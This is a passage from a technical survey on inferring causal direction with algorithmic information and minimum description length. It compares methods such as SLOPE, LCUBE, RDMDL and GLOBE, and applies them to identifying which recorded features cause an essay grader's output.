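Faithfulness and frugality cannot distinguish Markov equivalent graphs, but independence of conditionals sometimes can. Janzing and Schölkopf show this with a two-valued variable and a continuous one. Here, the first can be whether an essay is typed and the second its length. Suppose half the essays are typed, typed essays average 500 words and handwritten ones 300, and lengths within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80. If typing affects length, three numbers are enough to describe how length depends on typing. They are the midpoint between the averages (μ = 400), half the distance between them (λ = 100), and the standard deviation (σ = 80).

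In the reverse direction, the distribution of length comes first. It has two humps, and describing it takes the same three numbers. The chance that an essay of l words is typed is then

P(typed | l) = ½ [1 + tanh(λ(l − μ) / σ²)],

which gives 83% for 450 words. This curve needs μ and λ/σ², both of which follow from the numbers already used for the humps. The reverse graph therefore describes two quantities twice, and the postulate rejects it even without a comparison with the other direction. If the curve had its centre at 350 words and the humps stayed where they were, typed essays would no longer have normally distributed lengths. Only a carefully matched curve produces the simple pattern in the log.

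Janzing and Schölkopf also use a counting argument to explain why the wrong direction tends to need a longer description. If the source can have any of N distributions and the machine can be any of M, then the output distribution and the reversed mechanism can each take up to N × M forms. They prove that the description in the wrong direction is at most about twice as long as the description in the right one.

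The postulate would be most useful to the school for the edge between length and spelling errors. The school could not determine the direction of this edge from the log with one independence, so it could not tell whether a spell-checker would raise grades. If the relation is linear and everything is normally distributed, the postulate does not help, because describing either direction takes a variance, a coefficient and a noise variance. If the noise or the cause has some other distribution, the reversed relation cannot be linear with independent noise. Janzing and colleagues therefore argue that the linear direction is probably the causal one.

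The postulate can sometimes also reveal a hidden common cause. In an example from Janzing and Schölkopf, a fixed random string of n bits determines the distributions of two statistically independent variables. Describing the distributions separately takes 2n bits, but n bits are enough if the description gives the string once. A length and a grade with only two values each can't show a pattern like that. The length-driven and argument-driven graders at the start gave the same joint distribution of L and Ŷ, so the postulate can't be used to tell them apart.

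### Initial states and physical laws

Janzing and colleagues connect the postulate to the physical principle that a system's initial state shares no information with the law that then acts on it. In their example, a beam of particles hits an uneven wall, and only the positions of the outgoing particles contain information about the wall, much as a photograph records the past and not the future. If the incoming beam is the cause and the outgoing beam is the effect, the distribution of the cause is independent of the scattering mechanism, but the distribution of the effect is not independent of the reversed mechanism.

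The principle also implies something like the second law of thermodynamics, in that a reversible law cannot make an independent initial state simpler. If it could turn a complex initial state into a simple one, anyone who knew the law could describe the initial state briefly by giving the later state and running the law backwards. The initial state and the law would then share information, which the principle excludes.

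The physicists' exception matters more for graders. A person who knew the shape of the wall could aim the particles to match it, so the incoming beam would contain information about that shape. Janzing and colleagues keep the principle by treating the aiming as part of the mechanism and not calling the aimed beam an initial state. That is consistent, but it requires knowing that somebody aimed the beam, which a log of positions may not show. Janzing had already pointed out in *On causally asymmetric versions of Occam's Razor and their relation to thermodynamics* (2008) that one can build a device with any chosen causal graph and any distribution that satisfies the Markov condition for it. Therefore, no rule for inferring causes from observations can always be right.

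Some indirect evidence for the postulate comes from *semi-supervised learning*, in which a predictor trains partly on inputs without labels. If the input causes the label, the distribution of inputs should contain no information about how labels arise, so the unlabeled inputs should not help. Janzing and colleagues cite a survey of published results that found successes only where the label caused the input. They caution that unlabeled inputs can also help by making a predictor more accurate where inputs are common. The survey concerned the mechanisms that produce labels in the world, not the one that computes a predictor's output.

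### Obstacles to using the postulate

No program can compute K(s) for every string. Finding a way to compress two mechanisms together doesn't prove that they share information, because each may have a short description of its own that nobody has noticed, as was once true of the digits of π. Failing to find a joint compression doesn't prove that they share none. The true probabilities may also be uncomputable, which would make their complexity infinite. Janzing and Schölkopf express some unease about the complexity of a "true distribution" and construct a rule that uses only samples. It estimates the distribution of the cause from the whole log, and the mechanism from a subsample chosen so that it no longer reflects that distribution. Any information the two estimates still share counts as evidence against the graph.

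Lemeire and Janzing accept that nobody can apply the postulate directly, but defend it as the inspiration and justification for usable methods. Some of these methods replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable code length. Janzing and Schölkopf say it is unclear whether simply preferring the direction with the shorter total code follows from the algorithmic Markov condition.

The unspecified constants cause a separate problem. A program written in one language can run in another through an interpreter, so a string's complexity differs between two languages by at most the length of an interpreter. That length is negligible for strings of a million bits but not for a handful of coefficients. Janzing and colleagues reply that causal questions also depend on background knowledge. Any two human genomes share much information because both are human, and a language with the typical human genome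 built in would leave only the similarities that suggest a family relationship. Building in background knowledge helps when investigators agree on it, but it doesn't determine how many shared bits should count as significant.

When the log is small, a shorter description can save only a few bits. With 10,000 essays, the school can estimate a coefficient in the running example to within about 0.01, which fixes only its first six or seven binary digits. Even an exact cancellation would then save at most about seven bits, which is less than the length of most interpreters. Lemeire likewise restricts the postulate to sufficiently complex parameters, and detecting that complexity requires enough data.

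More data would not help if the mechanisms really depend on one another. The sea slug's ion pumps evolved to suit the water around them, and a developer can fit a grader to the essays it will mark. Comparing records from different settings may expose such a fit. Suppose a second school uses the same grader, but errors there rise by only 0.5 per unit of length instead of 0.8. The covariance of length and grade becomes 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 and their correlation about 0.29, and fewer than 100 essays would be enough to detect this. For cases where the causal model is not identifiable, Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, propose a framework in which causal structure emerges from compressing data across several environments. But if the vendor retrained the grader on each school's essays with the same aim, its coefficients would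 adjust to the new pupils and the cancellation could reappear at every school.

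## Inferring cause and effect with minimum description length

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but it is easy to compute how long a message is in a code fixed in advance. The principle of *minimum description length*, or MDL, chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest total message within such a class of codes. In its simplest form, the *two-part code*, the message describes a model M and then uses it to describe the data D:

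bits(M) + bits(D | M)

The first part of the message describes the model, and the second describes the record using that model. A more elaborate model lengthens the first part. If the model gives the record probability p, the second part takes about −log₂ p bits, so a better fit shortens it. As Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) explain in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, this approach compromises by searching one class of models instead of all programs, and by describing a sample instead of the distribution behind it.

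With two variables, the message gives every value of the supposed cause and then every value of the effect, using the cause to predict it:

bits(X → Y) = bits(M_X) + bits(x | M_X) + bits(M_Y|X) + bits(y | x, M_Y|X)

Here x and y are the two columns of data. The rule selects X → Y if this total is smaller than the total for Y → X, and selects neither if they are equal.

### One log coded in both directions

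Suppose a school has 600 essays, 150 each of 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. Let L be the number of hundreds of words above 200, so L is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The number of spelling errors is E = L² + noise, where the noise is 0, 1 or 2 equally often. A 200-word essay therefore has zero to two errors, and a 500-word essay has nine to eleven.

The code in this example rescales both columns to variance 1 and rounds them to the nearest 0.1. It treats the first column as normally distributed and predicts the second from the first with a quadratic curve, treating the residuals as normal too. Each coefficient takes ½ log₂ 600 ≈ 4.6 bits. If the curve leaves a share u of the second column's variance unexplained, the prediction saves 300 × log₂(1/u) bits.

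| | Length, then errors | Errors, then length |
|---|---|---|
| Variance left unexplained | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| First column | 3,221 bits | 3,221 bits |
| Second column | 1,939 bits | 2,236 bits |
| Three coefficients | 14 bits | 14 bits |
| Total | 5,174 bits | 5,471 bits |

The description in which length causes errors is about 297 bits shorter than the reverse. A more flexible curve would not change this result, because every function of the error count leaves at least 6.7% of the variance in length unexplained.

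If the code allowed only straight lines, both directions would have the same description length, because a straight line explains the same share of variance (here 87.1%) whichever variable it predicts. For the same reason, linear relations with normal noise show no asymmetry, however many essays the school logs.

Omitting the first column from the comparison can reverse the answer. In the original units, the quadratic leaves a residual variance of 0.67 when it predicts errors and 0.13 when it predicts length in hundreds of words. A score that compared only these variances would favour errors → length by more than 700 bits. If the school had recorded length in single words, the 0.13 would become about 1,280 and the same score would favour length → errors.

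### What Marx and Vreeken proved

The normal curve is a poor model of four lengths and a few whole numbers. A code that used the true probabilities would need 2 bits for each length and then 1.58 bits for the errors. In the other order, it would need 3.25 bits for the errors and then 0.33 bits for the length. Both total 3.58 bits per essay, so the data part of the message no longer favours either direction.

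This is the difficulty that Marx and Vreeken (2021) address in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*. The algorithmic independence of conditionals compares only descriptions of distributions, while MDL also counts the bits spent on data. They prove that if a joint distribution has finitely many possible values and rational probabilities, the expected length of the two-part description, measured in Kolmogorov complexity, is

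K(P_X) + K(P_Y|X) + H(P_XY)

up to a constant. H(P_XY) is the entropy of the pair, the average number of bits that the data need. Since it is the same in both directions, only the complexity of the models separates them. For the school's log, the model from length to errors is short: four equally likely lengths, then "square it and add 0, 1 or 2". The reverse model has to list ten possible error counts with unequal probabilities, and then give the possible lengths for each count.

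The theorem justifies the form of the two-part rule, but not every code that could be used with it. Marx and Vreeken show that the message reaches its ideal length when the model class contains both the true distribution of the cause and the true mechanism. In the quadratic example, the 297 bits came from the data part, because the chosen curves and normal residuals fit one direction better than the other. Practical scores often work this way, so their results depend on whether real mechanisms resemble the functions in the model class.

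Marx and Vreeken also warn against letting the description of a mechanism depend on the values of its input variable. The error counts in the log cluster just above the square numbers, so anyone who has seen them can guess much of the table that maps counts back to length. A code that exploits this avoids the repetition in the reverse description, but that repetition was the evidence against the reverse direction.

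### Additive noise

*Additive-noise models* provide a way to infer causal direction without counting bits. Such a model holds from X to Y if Y = f(X) + N, where the noise N is independent of X. In the example, it holds from length to errors because the noise has the same three values at every length. It fails from errors to length because the spread around any curve depends on the error count. An essay without errors always has 200 words, while an essay with one error is equally likely to have 200 or 300.

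The usual procedure fits a curve in each direction, tests whether the residuals are independent of the input, and accepts a direction only if it passes and the other fails. The MDL score above uses the size of the residuals instead.

In *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, Janzing and Steudel (2009) connect the two approaches. They consider the case where Y causes X but the data also fit an additive-noise model from X to Y. For smooth, positive densities, the distribution of Y would then follow from the mechanism P(X | Y) and a few extra numbers, so the distribution and the mechanism would have to match almost completely even though they arose separately.

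They also put a lower bound on the match. If X and Y each have m possible values, with m prime, and addition wraps around at m, then

I(P_Y : P_X|Y) ≥ K(P_Y) − 2 log₂ m

up to a constant, provided that f is not constant. With 13 values the deduction is about 7 bits, so nearly all the information in a complex P_Y would also be in the mechanism. The argument is weak when P_Y is simple, as a normal distribution is. Janzing and Steudel do not claim that nature always adds noise in this way. Their result is that a reversed cause would rarely imitate it.

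### Scores for pairs of variables

SLOPE, which Marx and Vreeken introduced in 2017, turned the two-part rule into a regression score. It works roughly as follows:

1. Fit Y from X by least squares, with one function for the whole range and further local functions where they help.
2. Count the bits for the choice of functions and for their coefficients, each written to a fixed precision.
3. Count the bits for the residuals as if they were normal, so that a smaller variance gives a shorter code.
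4. Repeat with X and Y exchanged, and choose the shorter total.

For the first column, SLOPE uses a uniform code at the data's finest resolution, which ignores the shape of the distribution.

LCUBE, from *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela, 2025), replaces these functions with cubic splines, cubic curves joined smoothly at points called knots. In each direction, it tries different numbers of evenly spaced knots, up to a set maximum, and keeps the spline with the shortest total code for the knots, coefficients and residuals. It assumes that the code for the first column is the same length in both directions. Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela prove that the ratio of the two scores then favours the true direction in the limit, with a tie if and only if the function is linear. They assume that the reverse function needs at least as many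 parameters and that the noise shrinks as the number of records grows, but adding essays to a real log does not reduce its noise.

Brogueira and Figueiredo argue that earlier methods neglect the description length of the cause. On a standard set of real cause-effect pairs, they tested how well the difference in this length between the two causal directions works alone. On a ranking measure where guessing scores 50%, it scored 53.7% for SLOPE, compared with 80.5% for the full method. Nearly all of SLOPE's success therefore came from the mechanism part of the message.

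The proposed method, RDMDL, keeps a conventional regression code for the mechanism but encodes the cause differently. It sets the precision with a rule for choosing histogram bar widths, measures how quickly the entropy grows as the bars get narrower, and uses that rate to estimate how many bits the values need at that precision. With this change, both parts of the message contribute to the decisions.

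### Results on real and simulated pairs

The real pairs come from the Tübingen collection, which has about a hundred pairs of variables whose causal direction is known. Brogueira and Figueiredo ran 17 existing methods on it alongside four versions of their own. The table gives some of their accuracies, including those on two simulated sets, one with nonlinear functions and additive noise and one where noise multiplies an S-shaped function. Guessing would get 50%.

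| Method | Basis of the decision | Tübingen | Additive noise | Multiplied noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | Two-part code | 73.3% | 18% | 7% |
| RDMDL (default) | Two-part code, new code for the cause | 71.9% | 49% | 6% |
| RECI | Regression error only | 70.5% | 18% | 13% |
| bQCD | Code based on quantiles | 69.6% | 100% | 100% |
| ANM | Independence of residuals | 60.4% | 51% | 62% |
| LCUBE | Two-part code with splines | 58.9% | 100% | 100% |

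SLOPE does best on the real pairs, but only by about three points over plain regression error. With so few pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is more than four points, so the order of the top four could easily be due to chance.

The results in the simulated columns are more worrying. SLOPE's accuracy of 7% means that it responded to a real asymmetry but got the direction wrong almost every time. LCUBE and bQCD made no mistakes on the same pairs. A school that knew neither the true functions nor the kind of noise could not tell from its own log which of these accuracies to expect.

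ANM's 51% accuracy on additive-noise data is odd, because additive noise is the method's central assumption. Bühlmann's CAM makes the same assumption and got every pair in that set right. Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela note that the results of additive-noise methods depend heavily on the independence test and the fitting algorithm. ANM's 60.4% accuracy on real pairs may therefore reflect one implementation more than the assumption itself.

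Rankings also depend on who runs the comparison. Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela reported 87 for LCUBE on the Tübingen pairs and 75 for SLOPPY, a successor to SLOPE, on a measure that gives more weight to a method's most confident decisions. Brogueira and Figueiredo reported 70.1 for LCUBE and 85.3 for SLOPPY on the same measure.

In the Tübingen pairs, causes tend to have fewer distinct values than effects, which a code can exploit. Brogueira and Figueiredo tested RDMDL on the pairs without this pattern, which carry 39% of the collection's weight, and its ranking performance held up. RDMDL is less stable on simulated additive-noise data, where its accuracy ranges from 49% to 76% depending on the histogram rule.

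### From pairs to whole graphs

Mian, Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Discovering Fully Oriented Causal Networks*, extend the two-part code to a graph over many variables. For each variable, the message lists its direct causes, describes a flexible regression on them, and encodes the residuals. Their algorithm, GLOBE, looks for a graph with a short total message:

1. Score both directions of every possible edge, and rank the edges by how much one direction saves over the other.
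2. Add the highest-ranked edge that creates no cycle. If a variable gains a new cause, check whether reversing any of its outgoing arrows would now shorten the message.
3. When no edges remain to add, remove causes one at a time wherever this saves bits.

GLOBE ignores small savings in description length because they can occur by chance. The probability of saving at least k bits by chance is at most 2^(−k), so a 1% significance level requires a saving of about 7 bits.

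In 100 simulated data sets with ten unrelated variables each, GLOBE produced no false edges. PC with a nonlinear independence test produced at least one in half of the sets, and the additive-noise method RESIT did so in 42%. Mian and colleagues also simulated dense graphs and measured the share of variable pairs for which the inferred graph would give the wrong effect of an intervention. With 1,000 records, the share was 0.26 for GLOBE and 0.42 for RESIT. PC leaves some edges undirected, and its share ranged from 0.20 to 0.54 depending on how one directs them, so GLOBE's lead is clear only over methods that direct every edge.

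GLOBE's guarantees assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes. For large samples, its score behaves like BIC, which measures complexity by counting parameters, so it cannot correct for a grader whose effects cancel. Directing the remaining edges also requires nonlinear functions and little noise. The guarantees apply to a search of all graphs, which GLOBE does not perform.

In a later paper, *Information-Theoretic Causal Discovery in Topological Order*, Xu, Mameche and Vreeken (2025) search for an order of the variables in which causes come before effects. They claim that their framework, TOPIC, can identify the full causal graph, even when the records come from more than one distribution, and that it often outperforms specialised methods on continuous, time-series and interventional data.

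In sequences of events, the order in time determines much of the causal order. *seq2cause* (2026) starts from an autoregressive model, which predicts each event from those before it. It then uses a two-part code to combine evidence from many sequences into one graph of event types. An arrow from "fire" to "smoke" is worth including if it shortens the code for the sequences by more than it lengthens the description of the graph.

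### Codes that learn as they go

Two-part codes suit models with few parameters. At 4.6 bits each, the weights of a neural network with a million parameters would take 4.6 million bits, while the whole log of 600 essays takes fewer than 6,500 without any model. A *prequential code* avoids this cost. It goes through the records in order, trains the model on those already sent, and uses it to predict the next:

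bits(y | x) = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, model trained on records 1 to i − 1)

The receiver can repeat the training, so the message doesn't need to contain the weights. A complicated model still makes the message longer, because it predicts badly until it has been trained on enough records.

The calculation is simple when each grade is either high or low. Suppose that after s high grades in t essays, the model assigns probability (s + 1)/(t + 2) to the next grade being high. Ten high grades in a row then have probability ½ × ⅔ × … × 10/11 = 1/11, so encoding them takes about 3.5 bits, compared with 10 bits if high and low grades were always treated as equally likely.

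For two features with two values each, using this rule in every cell barely distinguishes the two causal directions. With 400 essays, half of them typed and three quarters with a title, the totals for the two directions differ by log₂(201² / (301 × 101)) ≈ 0.4 bits, whatever the association between typing and titles, because the difference depends only on how evenly each feature splits. Replacing the cell counts with a neural network could favour a direction, but which one would depend on the patterns that network learns quickly. Changing how the code accounts for model complexity does not remove the dependence on the model class.

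*Structural Agnostic Modeling* (2018) extends MDL to several variables, but the graph remains undetermined if both causal directions have the same code length in the large-sample limit.

### Simulations that reveal the order

In simulated data the true causal graph is known, but the scale of the variables sometimes reveals it. Let X₁ have variance 1, and let X₂ be X₁ plus independent noise of variance 1. X₂ then has variance 2, and if the chain continues in the same way, each new variable has a higher variance than the last. Sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning.

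A score that adds up squared errors uses this automatically. In the true direction, the variance of the first variable plus the residual variance of the second is 1 + 1 = 2. In the reverse direction, the corresponding sum is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. A code based on the normal distribution adds logarithms instead, and log 1 + log 1 equals log 2 + log 0.5, so the two directions correctly tie. Rescaling both variables to variance 1 makes the squared errors tie as well.

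Researchers call the agreement between variance and causal order *varsortability*. *Sortability of Time Series Data* finds it in simulated time series and in some real ones, such as river flows. CERTAIN, where one of the paper's authors works, reports that other real data sets show little varsortability, and that continuous score-based methods such as DYNOTEARS perform better when varsortability is higher. A method that scores well on a simulated benchmark may therefore not perform as well on a log whose units are arbitrary.

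Rescaling the variables does not remove every clue to their causal order. In a chain of five variables built as above, the other four explain 50%, 75%, 83%, 88% and 80% of each variable's variance, in causal order. These shares do not depend on units, and sorting by them would misplace only the last variable. Such agreement with the causal order is called *R²-sortability*. Mian and colleagues standardised their simulated data, so the variances could not reveal the causal order, but these shares still could.

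### Hidden common causes

All the direction rules above assume that one variable causes the other. Suppose instead that a teacher sets four tasks, numbered Z = 0 to 3. Task Z calls for an essay of length L = Z and uses vocabulary that leads to Z² + noise errors, whatever the length. The log is the same as the one at the beginning of this section, so the quadratic code still favours length → errors by 297 bits, even though lengthening an essay would add no errors. If the tasks fixed the error count at Z and the length at Z² + noise, the same code would favour errors → length just as strongly.

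Adding the hidden variable to the message does not show whether it is the cause, because the total number of bits stays the same. With exact codes, the task takes 2 bits per essay, length takes none once the task is known, and the errors take 1.58. A hidden cause saves more bits than its description takes only when it shortens the code for several features at once and no recorded feature can do the same. It should therefore be easier to detect in a log with many features than in one with two.

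Marx and Vreeken mention a method by Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2019) that uses MDL to judge whether two variables are causally related or more likely to share a hidden cause. The benchmarks for direction cannot measure how well it does this. One simulated set includes a hidden common cause, and Brogueira and Figueiredo found accuracies on it of 54% for SLOPE, 67% for LCUBE and 86% for GPI, a related Bayesian method. These are slightly higher than on the matching set without a hidden cause. But every pair in the set also has a real arrow between its two variables, so a method that always reports an arrow is not penalised for doing so. The school's risk is inferring an arrow that does not exist, and testing for that requires pairs connected only by a hidden cause.

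## How the two criteria behave when the effect is a model's output

An essay exists before its grade, so no arrow in the true graph leaves Ŷ. Knowing the order of variables helps because, as Shojaie and Chen (2024) explain in *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings*, a complete causal order reduces learning a graph to choosing each variable's causes from the variables before it. This is feasible even with many more variables than records. The school wants only the causes of Ŷ, so it doesn't need to know the order of the features among themselves.

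The direct causes of Ŷ are then the smallest set of features that makes Ŷ independent of all the others, provided that two conditions hold. The log must omit nothing that affects the grade and is related to the recorded features. Every combination of feature values must also be possible, so no feature can be determined by the others. The derivation has three steps:

1. No feature is an effect of Ŷ, so by the Markov condition Ŷ is independent of the other features given its direct causes. The direct causes are therefore one set that does the job.
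2. If two sets do the job, the features they share do it too. Suppose that length L and errors E are enough, and that L and the number of distinct words W are also enough. At a given length, the chance of a high grade then depends only on E, but also only on W. Since every pairing of E and W can occur, it depends on neither, and L is enough alone. Repeating this argument leaves a single smallest set, which lies inside every other set that does the job.
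3. The direct causes include nothing outside this smallest set. Any extra cause would be independent of Ŷ given the other direct causes, and minimality rules that out.

The argument in step 2 follows a proof in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013). Step 3 uses Martinelli and colleagues' form of SGS-minimality, in which a variable must depend on each of its direct causes given the rest. The derivation assumes no other part of faithfulness.

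Minimality is also a weak assumption here. An arrow from L to Ŷ means that, at some setting of the other features, changing the length changes the distribution of grades. If essays with that setting can occur at different lengths, and no common cause is missing, the change appears in the log as a dependence between length and grade at that setting. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) proves a similar result for additive-noise models without requiring every combination of values to occur.

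Testing each feature given all the others finds these causes, but Shojaie and Chen show why this works only for one output at a time. Suppose the program also prints a pass or a fail, based on the grade and whether the essay was late. If the school looks for causes of passing among the features alone, length will look like a direct cause, although it acts only through the grade. If the school also conditions on passing when it looks for causes of the grade, lateness will look like a cause, because passing is a collider between lateness and grade.

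### The cancelling grader in bits

FCI deleted the edge from length to grade when the grader computed 0.4L − 0.5E, because length's direct effect on the grade and its effect through E cancelled. A two-part code for the grades keeps the edge. With 1,000 essays, each coefficient adds ½ log₂ 1,000 ≈ 5 bits to the code, and reducing the unexplained variance from v to w removes 500 log₂(v/w) bits.

| Features used | Variance left unexplained | Bits saved | Bits for coefficients | Net saving |
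|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length | 0.25 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Errors | 0.2176 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Length and errors | 0.16 | 322 | 10 | 312 |

Using length alone does not shorten the code, but adding it to a code that already uses errors removes about 222 bits and adds about 5. The shortest code therefore uses both features, which are the true causes.

A PC search deletes the edge between length and grade even if we specify that the grade comes last. Shojaie and Chen describe a version of PC that never conditions on variables later in the order than the pair it is testing. When all the features come before all the outputs, this version looks for arrows between features and outputs exactly as PC does, so it deletes the edge too. The code keeps length because it compares the grades with and without length while errors stay in the prediction.

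A search for the shortest code can also miss a cause if it adds features one at a time. In the grader with a British and an American dictionary, neither spelling nor dictionary saves any bits alone. Together they save about 296 bits per 1,000 essays, while encoding the three extra probabilities takes about 15 bits. A search would keep both features if it started with every feature and removed the useless ones, or if it tried pairs.

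### Weak causes

With a finite log, both approaches miss causes whose effects are small. A test at the 5% level keeps a feature if its estimated partial correlation with the grade exceeds about 1.96/√n, which is 0.062 for 1,000 essays. In a code, a feature with partial correlation r saves (n/2) log₂(1/(1 − r²)) bits and costs ½ log₂ n, so the code keeps it if r exceeds

√(1 − n^(−1/n)) ≈ √(ln n / n) = 0.083.

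A cause exactly at either limit would go undetected in half of all logs. A feature unrelated to the others reaches these limits when a change of one standard deviation in the feature changes the grade by about 5% and 7% of the grade's standard deviation, respectively. The stricter limit admits fewer irrelevant features. If the log had 50 of them, the test would keep 2.5 on average and the code about 0.4.

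A strong effect can fall below both limits if the feature hardly varies once the others are known. Suppose a feature changes the grade by a fifth of a standard deviation. If it is unrelated to the other features, its partial correlation is about 0.24, well above the limits. If its correlation with another feature is 0.99, the partial correlation drops to 0.035, and the school would need about 6,300 essays for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

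### Duplicate features

Suppose the log records length twice, in words (L) and in pages (D), with exactly 250 words to a page. The grader responds only to length, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the grade. As with the word count and the length bands, the grade is independent of each column given the other, so PC deletes the edges between both columns and the grade.

A code with either column saves about 322 bits for 1,000 essays. Adding the other column makes the code 5 bits longer, so the shortest code uses only one. Column order or a rounding error determines which one. Minimality can't break the tie, because step 2 of the derivation fails when most pairings of L and D are impossible. Sani and colleagues assume that no feature determines another. They say that such features would be a problem for most algorithms that learn causal structure, and conclude that somebody may have to select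 features beforehand.

The same problem can arise when neither feature determines the other, as in an example by Peters that carries over to essays. Suppose one task calls for 100 to 200 words and another for 400 to 500, and that longer essays have more sentences, with some variation. The grader rewards essays of more than 300 words and otherwise ignores length. The number of sentences doesn't determine the number of words, but it does reveal which task the pupil wrote for, and the grade depends on length only through the task. Words and grade are then independent given sentences, and sentences and grade are independent given words. Minimality is therefore satisfied by a graph with an arrow from words to grade and also by one with an arrow from sentences to grade. A few essays of intermediate length would make it possible to tell which graph is correct.

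Near-duplicate columns cause errors that become less common as the log grows. Suppose D is a rough measure of length whose correlation with L is 0.99, and the grader uses L. With 200 essays, PC would delete both edges in about two thirds of logs, and a code limited to one of the two columns would choose D in about 23%. With 1,000 essays, PC would keep L in more than 90% of logs, and the code would choose D in about 5%. If two columns are this similar, the school can avoid the problem by treating them as one feature and asking only whether length matters.

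### Missing features

If the log omits something the grader responds to, the smallest set still exists, but its members may be *proxies*, features that carry information about the missing cause but don't affect the grade themselves. For example, the grader may respond only to the quality of the argument, which the log doesn't record. Well-argued essays are usually long, so the code keeps length as a feature because it saves about 100 bits over 1,000 essays.

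A larger log makes the answer worse. Time allowed (T) is unrelated to this grader's marks overall, but it is related to them among essays of equal length. Adding T to length therefore saves about 0.005 bits per essay, while encoding the two extra probabilities takes log₂ n bits, where n is the number of essays. The code leaves T out at 1,000 essays but includes it from about 2,300 onwards, which gives it two false causes.

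FCI does better here because it assumes faithfulness. With T and the typing column K in the log, it correctly returns L ↔ Ŷ. But the same assumption gave the wrong result for the cancelling grader. In both logs, one feature is independent of the grade overall but dependent on it given another feature. FCI attributes this pattern to a hidden common cause in both cases, while the code attributes it to two direct effects. Each is right about one grader, and no rule that uses only these independences could be right about both.

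The choice therefore depends on whether missing features or cancelling effects are more likely. A log with a few columns certainly omits much of what an essay grader could respond to, while cancellation is only possible, which favours FCI. The code would be better for a predictor whose inputs are all in the record, such as a credit score computed from ten known fields.

Some columns can show, without the faithfulness assumption, that the log is missing a feature. The grading program never receives the timetable, so the time allowed, T, can affect the grade, Ŷ, only through the text. If the log contained every relevant property of the text, the Markov condition alone would make T and Ŷ independent given those properties. So if T appears in the smallest set, the school knows that its log is incomplete. The log may still be incomplete if T does not appear, because the missing feature may be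 unrelated to time.

Sani and colleagues tested FCI on the predictions of an image classifier. They generated 5,000 black-and-white images containing bars, circles and rectangles, and gave each a yes-or-no label. Vertical bars and circles made a "yes" more likely. Circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more likely, but rectangles had no effect on the label. A neural network trained on the pixels predicted the label with 81% accuracy. The researchers then left circles out of the list of features and ran FCI on the network's predictions.

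FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the output and linked rectangles to the output only through a hidden common cause. The evidence came from the horizontal bars, which affect rectangles but, in the simulated process, are unrelated to the label once vertical bars are known. This makes rectangles a collider. With enough images, the smallest set would have included rectangles as a proxy for circles.

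### Features recorded with error

A true cause makes its correlates irrelevant only if the log records it accurately. Suppose the grader computes 0.3L plus noise of variance 0.16 and ignores spelling, while errors still have a correlation of 0.8 with length. With exact lengths, errors and grade are independent given length. But suppose teachers estimated the lengths by eye, so that only 80% of the variance in the length column reflects real differences. The partial correlation of errors and grade given recorded length is then

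0.48 × (1 − 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.36 × 0.8)(1 − 0.64 × 0.8)] ≈ 0.16.

This is well above both limits for 1,000 essays. Including the error count in the code saves about 19 bits and adds 5, so the school would conclude that misspelling raises the grade. The error count is just a second measure of length that captures some of what the teachers' estimates miss.

More careful measurement would help, but more essays would not. If 95% of the recorded variance were real rather than recording error, the partial correlation would be 0.047, below both limits at 1,000 essays. But a test would usually detect a correlation of that size with about 3,500 essays, so with enough essays even a slight recording error produces a false cause.

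FCI also keeps the edge, because recorded length, errors and grade are all dependent on one another whatever the school conditions on. But its result, E o→ Ŷ, is not wrong, because it allows for a hidden common cause, which here is true length.

### Mechanisms fitted to their inputs

The algorithmic independence of conditionals requires that a description of how pupils write contain no information about how the grader marks. This is doubtful for a trained grader, because the grader was fitted to pupils' essays. Even if how teachers mark is independent of how pupils write, the rule the grader learns from those marks may not be. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) points out that learning from finite data may favour simple functions that fit well only where inputs are common.

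Janzing and Schölkopf (2018) work out the form of this dependence for linear models in *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models*. Regression multiplies the covariances between features and target by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, which magnifies chance fluctuations most in the directions where the features vary least. Suppose a grader learns from length (L) and errors (E), which have a correlation of 0.8, on so few essays that chance determines its coefficients. The variance of the coefficients is then nine times as large along L − E as along L + E. The two coefficients have opposite signs about 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they were set without regard to the pupils. Because longer essays contain more errors, opposite signs make the two effects of length partly cancel.

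A designer can also build in the dependence. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) gives the example of a *whitening matrix*, which turns correlated inputs into uncorrelated outputs and so has to match the inputs' covariance. A grader that marks E − 0.8L does something similar on a small scale, because 0.8 is a property of the pupils.

Training can also make the parts of a network depend on one another. *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (Besserve, Sun and colleagues, 2020) studies a toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, so only the product ab affects the fit. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, moved the two values towards a = b, so each layer's value revealed the other's. In a network that generated faces, one layer could still be altered independently after training, but another became harder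 to alter independently as training went on. These experiments concern dependence between layers inside generative models, not between a predictor and its input data.

Applying any of this to an essay grader is an inference, and it has limits. A grader trained on many essays, with access to everything the teachers responded to, could reproduce the teachers' rule, and would then share no more information with the pupils' writing than that rule did.

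The best defence of the postulate comes from Janzing and Schölkopf's 2008 paper. When an arrow is already known, they attribute any information shared by the source and the machine to a link between their designs. For a grader, that link is training. The shared information then suggests that the vendor trained the grader on similar essays, and it is not evidence against an arrow from length to grade.

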